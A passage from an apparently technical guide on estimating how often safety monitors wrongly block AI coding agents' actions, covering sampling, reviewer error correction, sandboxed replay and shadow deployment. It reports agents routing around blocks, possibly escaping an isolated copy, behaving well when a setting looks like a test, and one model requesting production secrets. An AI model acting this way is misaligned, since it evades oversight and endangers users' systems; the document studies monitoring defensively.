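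When harm is rare, a record with no false positives may not establish what share of a monitor's blocks are wrong. *The First Positive* shows this with a medical test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. The test had produced no false positives in 13,000 cases. If its false-positive rate were zero, every positive result would be correct, but if the rate were 1 in 13,000, only 4.9% would be. Detecting 90% of true cases instead of 100% matters far less, reducing the 4.9% to 4.5%. By the rule of three, the false-positive rate could be as high as 3 in 13,000, which would make fewer than 2% of positive results correct. A monitor that looks for very rare harm has the same problem, because a difference in its false-positive rate too small for any user to notice can determine whether most of its blocks are right.

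Telling two low rates apart takes a large sample. NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives a formula for testing whether a rate differs from a stated value:

*N* ≥ [(*z*₁ √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]².

*p*₀ is the stated rate and *p*₁ is the rate the test should be able to detect. *z*₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Suppose a developer states a false-positive rate of 0.2% and an evaluator wants to be able to detect a true rate of 0.4%. The formula gives about 4,950 benign actions, and a recommended correction of 1/(*p*₁ − *p*₀) adds 500. Detecting a true rate of 0.2% when the stated rate is 0.4% takes about 7,000 benign actions. Comparing two monitors on separate traffic, with both rates unknown, takes around 12,000 benign actions for each monitor.

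Narrowing the bounds requires counts of actions that someone has established to be benign, including any that the monitor blocked. A longer log can't replace these counts. With a million actions and 4,000 blocks, sampling error leaves the cap between 0.39% and 0.41%, but the false-positive rate could still be anything from zero up to the cap. Rates of 0.2% and 0.4% would both fit the data, even after a billion actions. Manski and Molinari both stress that more data of the same kind reduces sampling error, but only better data can narrow the bounds.

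A longer log helps when the operator only needs to show that the false-positive rate is below some threshold. With 10,000 actions and 40 blocks, the upper limit of 0.54% is slightly too high to show that the rate is below 0.5%. With 100,000 actions and 400 blocks, the upper limit would be about 0.44%, which is low enough even if every block was wrong.

### Harm that nobody noticed

The example assumed that the 10 known misses were the only ones. In practice some harm goes unnoticed, and an operator may count an action as benign only because nobody complained about it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that when a drug trial reports no side effects, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to a log with few reported incidents.

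Some actions counted as benign may have caused harm that went undetected. Reclassifying them as harmful hardly changes the false-positive rate, which is calculated over thousands of benign actions, but it can substantially change the miss rate, because only harmful actions are in that denominator.

| Harmful actions that actually ran | Highest possible false-positive rate | Lowest possible miss rate |
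|---|---|---|
| 10 (all detected) | 0.400% | 20% |
| 50 | 0.402% | 56% |
| 100 | 0.404% | 71% |
| 500 | 0.421% | 93% |

The cap on the false-positive rate would rise to 0.5% only if another 1,990 of the allowed actions, or one in five, were harmful. Undetected harm on that scale would be a more serious problem than false positives, so the cap is safe to quote even when incident reporting is poor.

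The 20% floor under the miss rate also holds if some harm went undetected, because more misses can only raise the rate. The floor would be too high if some reported incidents were not real misses. If 5 of the 10 turned out to have harmless explanations, it would fall to 5/45, or 11%. The floor gives little information about the likely miss rate. An operator who reports that a monitor "misses 20%" has assumed both that every block was right and that every miss was detected.

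Under the authorization standard, the number of reported incidents will fall far short of the number of misses, because many misses leave no damage to notice. Somebody may eventually notice the damage from a miss under the harm standard.

Reviewers can safely look for more misses, because the allowed actions have already run. But suppose they closely examined 1,000 randomly chosen actions from the 9,950 that seemed benign and found no harm. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the 9,950 could still be harmful, or about 30 actions, which is three times as many as the operator knew about.

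## Judging blocked actions without running them

Reviewers can examine blocked actions as well as allowed ones. For each block in a sample, they read what the agent proposed and what led up to it, then decide whether the monitor should have let the action through. The actions are never run, so a reviewer's mistake can't damage anyone's files. These judgments replace worst-case assumptions with evidence, but only if the evaluator also measures how often the reviewers are wrong.

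### Drawing the sample

If a monitor blocks 4,000 of the one million actions it reviews, reading 400 of the blocks is feasible, but a simple random sample of that size would include few of the rarer kinds. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the blocks into groups and drawing at random from each.

| Kind of blocked action | Blocks in the log | Blocks sampled | Judged benign |
|---|---|---|---|
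| Pushes to a repository | 2,400 | 160 | 136 (85%) |
| Deletions | 1,200 | 120 | 78 (65%) |
| Uploads and uses of credentials | 400 | 120 | 54 (45%) |

The overall estimate weights each group by its share of all blocks: 0.6 × 85% + 0.3 × 65% + 0.1 × 45% = 75%. Pooling the 400 labels without weights would give 67%, because uploads make up 30% of the sample but only 10% of the log. A simple random sample would have contained about 40 uploads, too few for a precise estimate for that group.

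The sample has to come from the complete log, because the lists of recent denials shown to users are incomplete. OpenAI's Codex, for example, keeps at most ten per conversation. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), which tested whether coding agents obey a rules file, had a similar gap. Its testing software never submitted 70 flagged messages for review, and several reported rates rose after a second pass covered them.

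### What to show the reviewers

Besides the session and the user's standing rules, a reviewer needs the facts that determine what the command would do, such as the contents of any script it runs, whether the target repository is public, and whether uncommitted work could be lost. As in the Makefile case, a reviewer may learn little from the command alone. For example, `python3 setup.py`, a command discussed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), runs whatever code the script contains.

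The evaluator should hide the monitor's verdict and reason from reviewers, because a reviewer who knows that a monitor blocked an action will look for something wrong with it. Reviewers should see the agent's own justification only after they record a first label. Anthropic found that its classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions when it could also read the agent's messages and tool output, and the agent's messages may persuade people just as easily. Unlike the classifier, reviewers should see the tool output from the start, since it may show where the agent got a job number or a file path.

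Hiding the monitor's verdict from reviewers doesn't help if every action they review was blocked. The evaluator can fix this by mixing in actions whose correct label is already known, such as 200 benign and 100 harmful actions alongside 400 blocked ones. The benign actions can be ones the monitor allowed, that the user clearly requested, and that did no damage. The harmful ones can come from incident records, or the evaluator can alter a real command so that it exceeds what the user permitted. Reviewers only read the altered command, so it never has to be run. Their labels on these 300 actions also show how often they mislabel benign and harmful actions.

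Two people label every item independently, and a third settles disagreements without seeing the earlier labels. The known items go through the same steps, so the measured error rates apply to the final labels rather than a single reviewer's. At three minutes per reading, 700 items would take the two main reviewers 70 hours in total.

Raw agreement between reviewers flatters them, because two people who call most things benign will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

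κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two reviewers each call 75% of the blocks benign, they would agree on 62.5% of them by chance. Observed agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of 0.6. A low kappa usually means that the written standard is unclear, but a high one doesn't show that the labels are right. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), three people labeled 120 software tools by the kind of consequence each could have, and agreed closely (0.88 to 0.89 on the paper's measures). They had read only the tools' names, descriptions and input formats, so they could all have been wrong about a tool that did something its description left out.

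### How often people catch a dangerous command

In the largest test of human review of agents' commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor in 2026. The testers believed they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no harm.

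The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's head-to-head figures are enough to calculate the rest of the comparison.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked about the same share throughout.

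The study measured only how well the testers and auto mode caught dangerous commands, so a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic gives no figure for the harmless commands that either one stopped in those sessions. The testers also had less to lose than a developer whose own database is at stake, and they were trying to get through a coding task. A reviewer whose only job is to judge each command should do considerably better than 13.6%. But reviewers may still get worse over a session, as the testers did. An evaluator should keep sittings short and spread the planted commands across them, so that the measured rates include errors caused by fatigue.

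### What a user's approval proves

Treating a user's approval as the label would save a lot of work. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. Most of those prompts were probably for harmless commands, so a high approval rate is not in itself a sign of carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read some requests closely.

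The tester study provides a way to estimate how strongly a user's approval indicates that an action is benign. Suppose users approve 97% of benign requests and, like the testers, 86.4% of dangerous ones. An approval then multiplies the odds that an action is benign by 0.97/0.864, or 1.12, which would raise a 50% probability to only 53%. A denial would be stronger evidence, lowering the probability from 50% to 18%.

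Other reviewers did better in a different setting. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to decide on every action approved 94.1% of the required actions and 40.3% of the excessive ones. At those rates, if half of all actions were required, an approved action would have a 70% chance of being required. Approval rates varied widely between actions. In this group, 88% let the assistant phone the airport unasked, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was traveling.

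Even careful developers often approve actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code that agents write, 61% said the same. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%), perhaps because heavy users both hear of more problems and face more prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, and concluded that designers of permission systems should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

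An evaluation that treats approved requests as benign, as Trębacz and colleagues did for Auto-review, will therefore mislabel some harmful ones. If the monitor rightly blocks those, each block counts as a false alarm. A user's approval also doesn't show that the original request covered the action, because clicking "yes" gives new permission.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Let *a* be the chance that reviewers call a benign action benign, and *b* the chance that they call a harmful action benign. If *t* is the true benign share of the blocked actions, reviewers will call this share of them benign:

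observed share = *a* × *t* + *b* × (1 − *t*).

Rearranging gives

*t* = (observed share − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI graders. In the stratified sample, the reviewers judged 75% of the blocks benign. If *a* is 0.95 and *b* is 0.30, the true share is (0.75 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30), or 69%. Reviewers would then judge 95% of the benign blocks and 30% of the other blocks benign, which gives the observed 75%.

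The correction works badly when reviewers can hardly tell benign actions from harmful ones. With *a* = 0.97 and *b* = 0.864, the rates used above for users clicking through prompts, the denominator is 0.106. An observed share of 90% then gives an estimated true share of 34%, and an observed share of 91% gives 43%. A few careless labels could shift the observed share by one point, which would move the estimate by about nine points. Any observed share below 86.4% gives a negative estimate.

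*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a real case of this failure, in which an AI grader checking a commercial chat agent reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. No correction can recover the defect rate when the grader reports zero defects.

The margin of error has to include the uncertainty in *a* and *b*, which themselves come from samples. An approximate formula for the variance is

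Var(*t*) ≈ [Var(observed share) + *t*² Var(*a*) + (1 − *t*)² Var(*b*)] / (*a* − *b*)².

If the 0.95 comes from 200 known benign actions and the 0.30 from 100 known harmful ones, the 95% interval for the benign share runs from about 61% to 78%. Without the correction, the interval would be 71% to 79%, which is narrower but centered on the wrong number. This calculation assumes the blocks come from different sessions. When they don't, the evaluator can use a bootstrap, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does for reviews of scientific papers. That study redrew whole papers at random 10,000 times, drew new error rates each time, and took the middle 95% of the corrected results. For a monitor's log, the evaluator would redraw whole sessions instead.

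If 995,000 of the allowed actions were benign, and so were 69% of the 4,000 blocked actions (about 2,770), the monitor's false-positive rate is 0.28%, with a range of 0.24% to 0.31%. From the log alone, we could only tell that the rate was between 0% and 0.40%.

This estimate assumes that reviewers judge real blocked actions as they judge the known ones, and that assumption is weak. Planted commands tend to be blatant. If reviewers judged 30% of them benign but would do the same for 50% of the subtler harmful actions in the log, the true benign share would be 56% instead of 69%, and the false-positive rate would be 0.22%. The known benign actions probably bias the estimate in the other direction, because they come from actions the monitor allowed and so are likely to look more innocent than the benign ones it blocked. If reviewers recognized only 85% of the blocked benign actions, the true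 share would be 82% and the false-positive rate 0.33%. An evaluator should publish such a range and choose known items that resemble the blocked ones, such as force-pushes that the user had requested.

### Letting a model grade the rest

A model can label all 4,000 blocks in minutes, but its errors don't average out however many it labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two sources. The model grades everything, humans label a random sample, and the evaluator uses the sample to measure how far the model's average is off. For *N* blocks with only a model label *f* and *n* blocks with both a model label and a human label *Y*,

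estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f* − (1/*n*) Σ (*f* − *Y*).

The first average covers the blocks that only the model graded. The second covers the human sample and measures the model's bias.

Suppose the human sample is a simple random one of 400 blocks. Humans call 75% of them benign and the model calls 82% benign, so the model is seven points too generous. On the other 3,600 blocks the model's figure is 80%, and the estimate is 80% − 7%, or 73%. The 95% margin of error is

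1.96 × √(σ²(*f* − *Y*)/*n* + σ²(*f*)/*N*),

where σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets. If the model and the humans disagree on 13% of the sample, the margin is 3.7 points, compared with 4.2 for the human labels alone. Getting the same precision from human labels alone would take about 525 of them, so the model's 3,600 labels are worth roughly 125 human ones.

If the model grades poorly, adding its labels can make the interval wider than it would be with human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this by choosing how much weight to give the model's labels. In the example, the best weight is about 0.64, which gives an estimate of 74% with a margin of 3.4 points.

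More model labels would add little. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that model labels can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of labels. Here ρ is about 0.63, so even unlimited model labels could make the estimate no more precise than having 1.7 times as many human labels would. They also showed that high agreement doesn't guarantee low bias, since a grader that agrees with the correct labels 90% of the time can still misstate the overall share by ten points in either direction.

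Prediction-powered inference needs no assumption about how the model works, but the human sample must come from the same population as the rest. Using those 400 labels to adjust the grader's prompt would make them unreliable for measuring its bias. The method also treats the human labels as the truth. It estimates what the reviewers would have said about all 4,000 blocks, so the estimate still needs correcting for their error rates. Applying the earlier correction to the 74% gives 67%.

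An evaluator could instead apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to the grader. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the grader's measured error rates can then carry over to other systems, provided the grader is equally accurate on them. For monitors, an evaluator could reuse last month's human labels to correct the grader's results on this month's log. This is risky if the agent or monitor has changed, because the mix of blocked actions changes too.

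### When graders make the same mistakes

A grader that resembles the monitor may repeat its errors. If both misread a harmless command as dangerous, the grader will confirm the block and the measured false-positive rate will be too low. Using several graders helps less when they tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of ten AI judges had an average correlation of 0.21. By the standard formula for averaging correlated measurements, ten such judges carry about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), using five votes from a small model instead of one raised its accuracy on a benchmark for judges only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

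A grader from a different company may still share the monitor's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more similar errors, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. A different type of grader may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all of one specialized decision model's confident errors. The problem may also be getting worse, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models improve.

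Having people review a random sample of blocked actions exposes errors that models share with each other, but not errors that people share with the models. Anthropic's tester study hints that people and monitors do miss some of the same things. Testers caught 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it missed. However, these were dangerous commands that looked safe. False alarms come from safe commands that look dangerous, and nobody has published a similar comparison for those.

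### Labels that users choose to give

Some users label blocks without being asked, by overriding them. In Codex, a user can type `/approve`, pick a recent denial and authorize one retry of that exact action. Auto-review then checks the retry with the override as context, and can still block it if its policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial. Trębacz and colleagues list overrides among the signals that OpenAI monitors in production.

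An override takes more effort than clicking "yes" on a prompt, so it probably reflects more thought. It also lets the action run, which reveals the outcome but loses the safety of reviewing the action without running it. The labels are self-selected because users override the blocks they notice and care about, and they may never learn of a block if the agent finds another route by itself. If users overrode 200 of the 4,000 blocks and 180 of those actions did no harm, then at least 180 blocks, or 4.5%, were wrong under the harm standard. Any number of the other 3,800 blocks, from none to all, could also have been wrong.

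Some overrides are also mistakes. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model allowed some of the assistant's actions and sent the rest to the participant for approval. It sent all seven actions that went beyond the user's request, and participants approved 46% of them. An evaluator who treated every approval as proof of a false alarm would have misclassified nearly half of the model's correct warnings.

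An operator can remove the self-selection by choosing denials at random and asking the affected users soon afterwards whether they wanted the action. The question should make clear that answering won't run the action, so that a user who just wants to get on with the task has no reason to say yes. Some users won't answer, and the evaluator has to count their cases as unknown.

### What reading can't settle

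Review mainly puts privacy at risk, because sessions can contain credentials and confidential code. When Anthropic graded production sessions for harm, it used only sessions from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. But people who agree may work on less sensitive projects, so their blocks may not be typical.

Some blocked actions can't be judged from the record. A script may have changed since the block, or the action's effect may have depended on what was in a database at the time. Marking these cases "unclear" widens the range of possible estimates. If a tenth of the blocks are unclear, the observed benign share spans 10 percentage points, and dividing by the 0.65 in the correction widens that to about 15. Adding reviewers wouldn't narrow the range, because they would all be missing the same facts.

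## Running blocked actions in an isolated copy

A reviewer who can't tell from the record what a blocked script would have deleted can safely run it in an isolated copy of the user's environment that has no access to the real files and services. The evaluator deletes the copy afterwards. The run shows what the action would have changed, but the reviewer still has to judge from the session whether the user had permitted the change.

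### From snapshot to comparison

1. Save the state of the machine at the moment of the block. By the next day, other work may have changed the files that the action depended on.
2. Start a copy from the saved state in a separate virtual machine.
3. Replace real passwords and access keys with worthless ones, and cut the network connection.
4. Run the exact command that the monitor blocked.
5. Compare the state before and after, and list everything the command read or tried to contact.
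6. Delete the copy.

The saved state has to include running programs as well as files. *DeltaBox* (2026), which describes a system for saving and restoring agents' workspaces, explains that restoring only the files leaves running programs with file contents in memory that no longer exist on disk. The paper reports that existing tools take between about 0.1 and 2 seconds to save or restore a whole virtual machine. This adds little time overall for a monitor that blocks 1% of the actions it reviews, because the operator needs a snapshot only when the monitor blocks something. Protecting every operation adds more. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) measured a slowdown of 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds per operation.

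The comparison should cover the whole machine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 207 cases of agents misusing files, including both incidents and demonstrated attacks. Of the cases it could classify, 42% involved harm outside the project folder. Comparing versions with Git, the usual tool for tracking changes to code, would also miss any files that Git is set to ignore, which are often the sensitive ones.

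Removing credentials and network access makes some commands fail. In the same study, some sandboxes stopped test suites and builds from running. A script that downloads a settings file before it deletes anything would stop at the download and leave the copy untouched. The evaluator should label such a run "unclear", because the script might have done damage on the real machine.

### A deletion and a message

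Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space, and the monitor blocks a command that deletes a folder called "cache". The evaluator runs the command in an isolated copy, where it removes 1,200 files, all from that folder. The evaluator then runs the project's build, which recreates 1,197 of them. The other three are spreadsheets that somebody filled in by hand, with no backup on the machine, so the block was probably right. The evaluator could not have found the spreadsheets by reading the command. The evidence is good because everything the command touched was inside the copy. If the folder had contained a link to a shared drive, the evaluator would have had to copy the drive too or treat any damage there as unknown.

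Blocked messages are harder to evaluate in a copy. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates an outage, reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarizes them, and prepares a message to the engineers on call. If a monitor blocks the message and the evaluator runs the command in a copy without a network, the command fails. The evaluator can still capture the text and check it for the key, but can't find out who would have read the message or what they would have done with it. The summary may also contain the key in an altered form, so the evaluator has to trace where the text came from.

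Cordon, the paper's system for this kind of case, makes local changes in a shadow copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. In a test on 45 risky workflows, it stopped all 45 before they took effect, while methods modeled on existing defenses stopped 14. An evaluator can inspect a message held in the outbox but can't observe what sending it would have caused.

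Other systems let an action happen and then reverse it with a second action, which engineers call compensation. *POLAR* (2026) describes several systems that prepare or record these reversing steps for agents. *Atomix* (2026) uses compensation for effects that can be reversed, and delays irreversible ones until the whole transaction is ready to go through. Restoring files does not undo every effect. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing* points out that a web request can't be "un-sent", and that an agent that has rented a cloud server needs a separate command to shut it down. Compensation cannot replace an isolated copy, because the action affects the real world first, and somebody may read an email or act on it before the correction arrives.

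### Four levels of realism

Some commands have a rehearsal option called a dry run. For example, `git push --dry-run` lists the branches that a push would change or delete, without making the changes. In the branch-deletion case, it would name the branches at risk but not show whether a colleague needed any of them. A dry run reports only what the command's programmers chose to report, and most scripts don't have one. It can also cause harm, since some dry runs still execute part of the command. `make -n` prints a Makefile's instructions instead of running them, but it still runs any line marked with a plus sign.

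A full copy of the machine gives the best evidence about local damage, because the command really runs. In the Makefile experiment described earlier, a report from such a run eliminated nearly all of an AI approver's wrong blocks.

If the action needs an outside service, the evaluator can add an imitation of that service to the copy, such as a fake payment server that accepts a transfer and returns a plausible receipt. The command can then run to the end while the imitation records the command's requests. However, the imitation follows only the rules its builder thought to include.

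*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested guards that stop an agent from changing a record if something has changed since the agent last looked. The tests used both an imitation database and a real one. Suppose an agent is about to publish a dataset that passed its checks. Publishing is still safe if somebody has since updated an audit note, but not if the dataset has since failed a check. The researchers measured false positives directly by replaying identical proposals under each guard and counting a block as wrong if the change would have gone through safely without the guard.

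In 1,600 scripted cases on the real database, something had changed but the action was still safe. A guard that reacted to any change anywhere blocked all 1,600. One that checked the record's version number blocked 80%, and one that checked only the facts relevant to safety blocked none. The researchers chose the mix of cases, so these percentages don't predict the rates on live traffic.

The imitation and the real database gave very similar results for these three guards. But only the tests on the real database could show that the version guard let through unsafe changes in 4.9% of decisions when it relied on a version number supplied by the agent. The guard with no wrong blocks allowed all five kinds of hazard that its rules did not cover, including the deletion of a file that another job had just started to use.

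The least realistic option is to ask a model what the action would do. Nothing runs, so nothing can escape. The model can also describe outside or delayed effects that a copy can't reproduce, but its description may be wrong.

### How well models predict consequences

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built SafePred, a guard that predicts an action's immediate and later consequences before deciding whether to allow it. In one of their examples, an agent gets a project running by upgrading the computer's built-in version of Python, but this breaks other software that relied on the old version. On recorded steps by web agents, SafePred labeled 90.6% of actions correctly and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe ones. A guard that makes no such predictions, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, labeled 89.4% correctly and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the safe ones. Prediction therefore gained about one point of accuracy,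 with nearly twice the false-positive rate. The recordings came from a benchmark of planted instructions, which the paper treats as a short-term risk, so the comparison doesn't test SafePred's main purpose, foreseeing delayed harm.

Accuracy is a poor measure when harm is rare. If 5% of actions are risky, a model that never gives a warning is 95% accurate. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on recorded sessions and found that some with high accuracy missed many of the risky actions. Several models also caught a much smaller share of risks when they had to look beyond the current action.

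Models often fail to predict what a terminal will print. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) compared a model's predictions with the real responses and found 69.9% of them correct, rising to 78.3% after special training. Predictions are probably worse for wrongly blocked actions than for actions in general, because a monitor mostly blocks things that look dangerous. In the Makefile experiment, predicted effects did not reduce the approver's wrong blocks. A model's predictions can help an evaluator choose which blocked actions to run in a copy, but they shouldn't replace running them.

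### Running whole tasks with and without a guard

An evaluator can also copy the starting point of a task and let the agent work through it once with a guard and once without. Dai and Wang (2026) did this with 100 coding tasks in *AGENTGUARD*. Each task contained one step designed to provoke misbehavior, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. Claude Code attempted every task three times with the guard and three times without it, starting each time from a fresh copy of the same project. Three reviewers then judged what the guard had changed in each of the 300 guarded runs.

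| Effect of the guard | Runs |
|---|---|
| Prevented misbehavior, no legitimate work lost | 100 |
| Prevented misbehavior, some legitimate work lost | 29 |
| No effect | 139 |
| Legitimate work lost, nothing prevented | 25 |
| Caused new misbehavior | 6 |
| Caused new misbehavior and lost legitimate work | 1 |

The paper counts 129 safety gains and 32 adverse effects. But legitimate work was also lost in the 29 runs in the second row, so the guard deprived the user of something useful in 55 runs, or 18%. Even so, the share of runs in which everything was handled correctly rose from 21.7% to 35.0%.

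None of these figures is a false-positive rate, because AgentGuard gives the agent extra instructions and doesn't block its actions. The tasks were also much more treacherous than ordinary work, and the reviewers could see which runs used AgentGuard.

Paired runs measure what happens after a guard intervenes, which labels on single actions leave out. After a wrong block, an agent may find another route with little loss, abandon the rest of the task, or try something worse. The wording of the refusal can greatly affect what the agent does next. When Zheng and colleagues correctly blocked an unsafe change and told agents only that the record's version had changed, the agents tried again in 48.2% of cases. When the refusal gave the condition that had failed and the value found, they tried again in 1.6%. Zhao and colleagues kept a guard's verdicts but replaced its explanations to the agent with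 irrelevant text. The safety score rose by 3.5 points, but task completion fell by 10.5.

A guard that judges single actions well may also do little to improve how an agent completes whole tasks. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) found that a guard judged 79.9% of 324 single actions correctly. Adding it to an agent working on 45 computer tasks reduced the number completed unsafely only from 17 to 15, and the number completed safely stayed at 28.

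To measure how much a particular block hinders an agent, an evaluator can make two copies of the session at the moment of the block, enforce the block in one, allow the action in the other, and let the agent continue in both. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes the mechanism this requires. The mechanism restores the agent's context along with its environment, and reuses logged model outputs instead of generating them again, so both copies can start from the same history.

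One pair of runs is weak evidence because an agent's results vary from run to run. If an agent succeeds half the time regardless of the guard, two sets of three runs will have different numbers of successes 69% of the time. The evaluator therefore has to average over many sessions. Even with 100 tasks, the 95% interval for AgentGuard's gain in successful runs was 5.3 to 21.7 percentage points.

### How far to trust the copy

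Replaying one fixed command in the copy is about as safe as reading it, provided the isolation holds. Letting an agent continue in the copy is riskier because the agent can look for a way out, and one leftover access key might be enough for it to escape.

An agent that keeps running in the copy may also act differently if the copy looks artificial. Worthless passwords, an empty inbox or a payment server that responds instantly could suggest a test, and an agent with a hidden goal would then have a reason to behave well. Replaying a fixed command avoids this problem because the agent has already chosen the action.

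An evaluator can check the copies' accuracy by running some allowed actions in them and comparing the results with what really happened. If the results match for 190 of 200 actions, the copies are wrong about 5% of the time on actions of that kind. They will probably be less accurate on blocked actions, which more often involve outside services. In the earlier example of 4,000 blocks, 70% were pushes, uploads or uses of credentials. A stand-in repository can show exactly which files a push would change, but not whether the push would trigger a release to customers.

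Delayed harm is hard to detect for the same reason. An evaluator can leave a copy running for a week, but the harm from a deleted backup won't appear because nobody will need to restore it. Zhao and colleagues also found that testing each action in a sandbox before allowing it did not prevent violations later in the task. A clean result for one action is therefore weak evidence about later ones.

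Even a complete list of changes may not show whether the user authorized them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* tested an agent on 11 tasks with hidden damage, giving it such a list after every command. The agent noticed and undid the damage in 8 tasks. In the other 3, it accepted the changes as normal, including a deployment script's deletion of the project's source folder. A human reviewer who doesn't know what the user asked for could make the same mistake.

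Isolated copies are most useful for blocks that reviewers could not judge from the record. Suppose 40 of 400 sampled blocks were unclear, leaving a range of 10 percentage points in the share judged benign. If running the actions in copies settles the 28 cases that depend on local files, the range shrinks to 3 points. The other 12 stay unclear because they depend on outside services or later events.

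## Running the monitor without letting it block

In a shadow deployment, the operator runs the monitor on live actions and records its verdicts, but doesn't let it block anything. Actions the monitor would have stopped go ahead unless another safeguard stops them, so the operator can see what an isolated copy can't show, such as what happens once an action reaches a colleague, a customer or an outside service.

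Computer security used this method long before AI agents existed. A website can send browsers a content security policy, which lists the sources its pages may load scripts from. If the website sends the policy in report-only mode, the browser loads everything as usual and reports what the policy would have blocked. SELinux, which restricts what programs on a Linux machine may do, has a similar permissive mode. Some products for AI agents now offer the same option. Datadog, which sells software-monitoring tools, lets customers start its AI Guard in a monitor-only mode, review the false positives, and turn on blocking later.

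### Setting up a shadow run

1. Freeze the monitor: its model version, instructions, threshold and list of trusted services. Start a new run if any of them changes.
2. Score each action that the blocking version would review, at the moment the agent proposes it. Store the verdict and the exact input.
3. Hide the verdict from the agent and the user.
4. Let the existing safeguards decide whether the action runs, and record what they decide.
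5. Follow every action for the same fixed period, such as 30 days, and look for damage instead of waiting for complaints.
6. Label the would-be blocks under the written standard, mixed with some unflagged actions.

The operator should also record any change to the agent, because a monitor's flags depend on what the agent does. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a monitor with several rules, one of which ended a run after the agent's second tool error. When the researchers gave the agent a description of the format each tool expected, most malformed calls disappeared, and that rule then fired on only 2.7% of runs.

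Silent scoring doesn't seem to affect agents. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models requests for forbidden data, such as patient records. Some runs had no monitor, some had rules that only logged violations, and some had rules that blocked them. Logging changed the share of runs without forbidden tool calls by at most 2.7 percentage points for any model, a difference that could be due to chance. But an agent that expects a safeguard may be less careful. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized that the prompt was trying to manipulate it, but still requested four production secrets, reasoning that the access controls would check whether the user had permission.

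The operator should decide how to interpret the results before seeing them, because the people running the test usually built the monitor and want to switch it on. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) set criteria in advance for a program that checks an AI agent system's reports to its user for errors presented as findings. The program could leave shadow mode only if it had no recurring false alarms left to fix, had either caught a real error or raised no flags at all, and cost almost nothing on days without flags.

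In the first live run, a rule against repeated filler text wrongly fired on a star-rating field that about ten content sources shared. The false alarm would have recurred every day. Wu fixed the rule the same day, and the program then raised no flags during 26 days in shadow mode or on the 12 days recorded after Wu switched it on. With no flags, the share of flags that are wrong is zero divided by zero, so Wu reported it as undefined. The rule of three would still give an upper limit on the false-positive rate.

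If a monitor raises no flags, it may not be working. While preparing to leave shadow mode, Wu found that the program had never loaded the setting meant to switch it on, and that its test suite had been adding made-up failures to the live records for about two months. An operator can catch such faults by regularly sending the monitor a few dangerous commands as text, with nothing to execute them, and checking that flags appear in the log.

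### From flags to a false-positive rate

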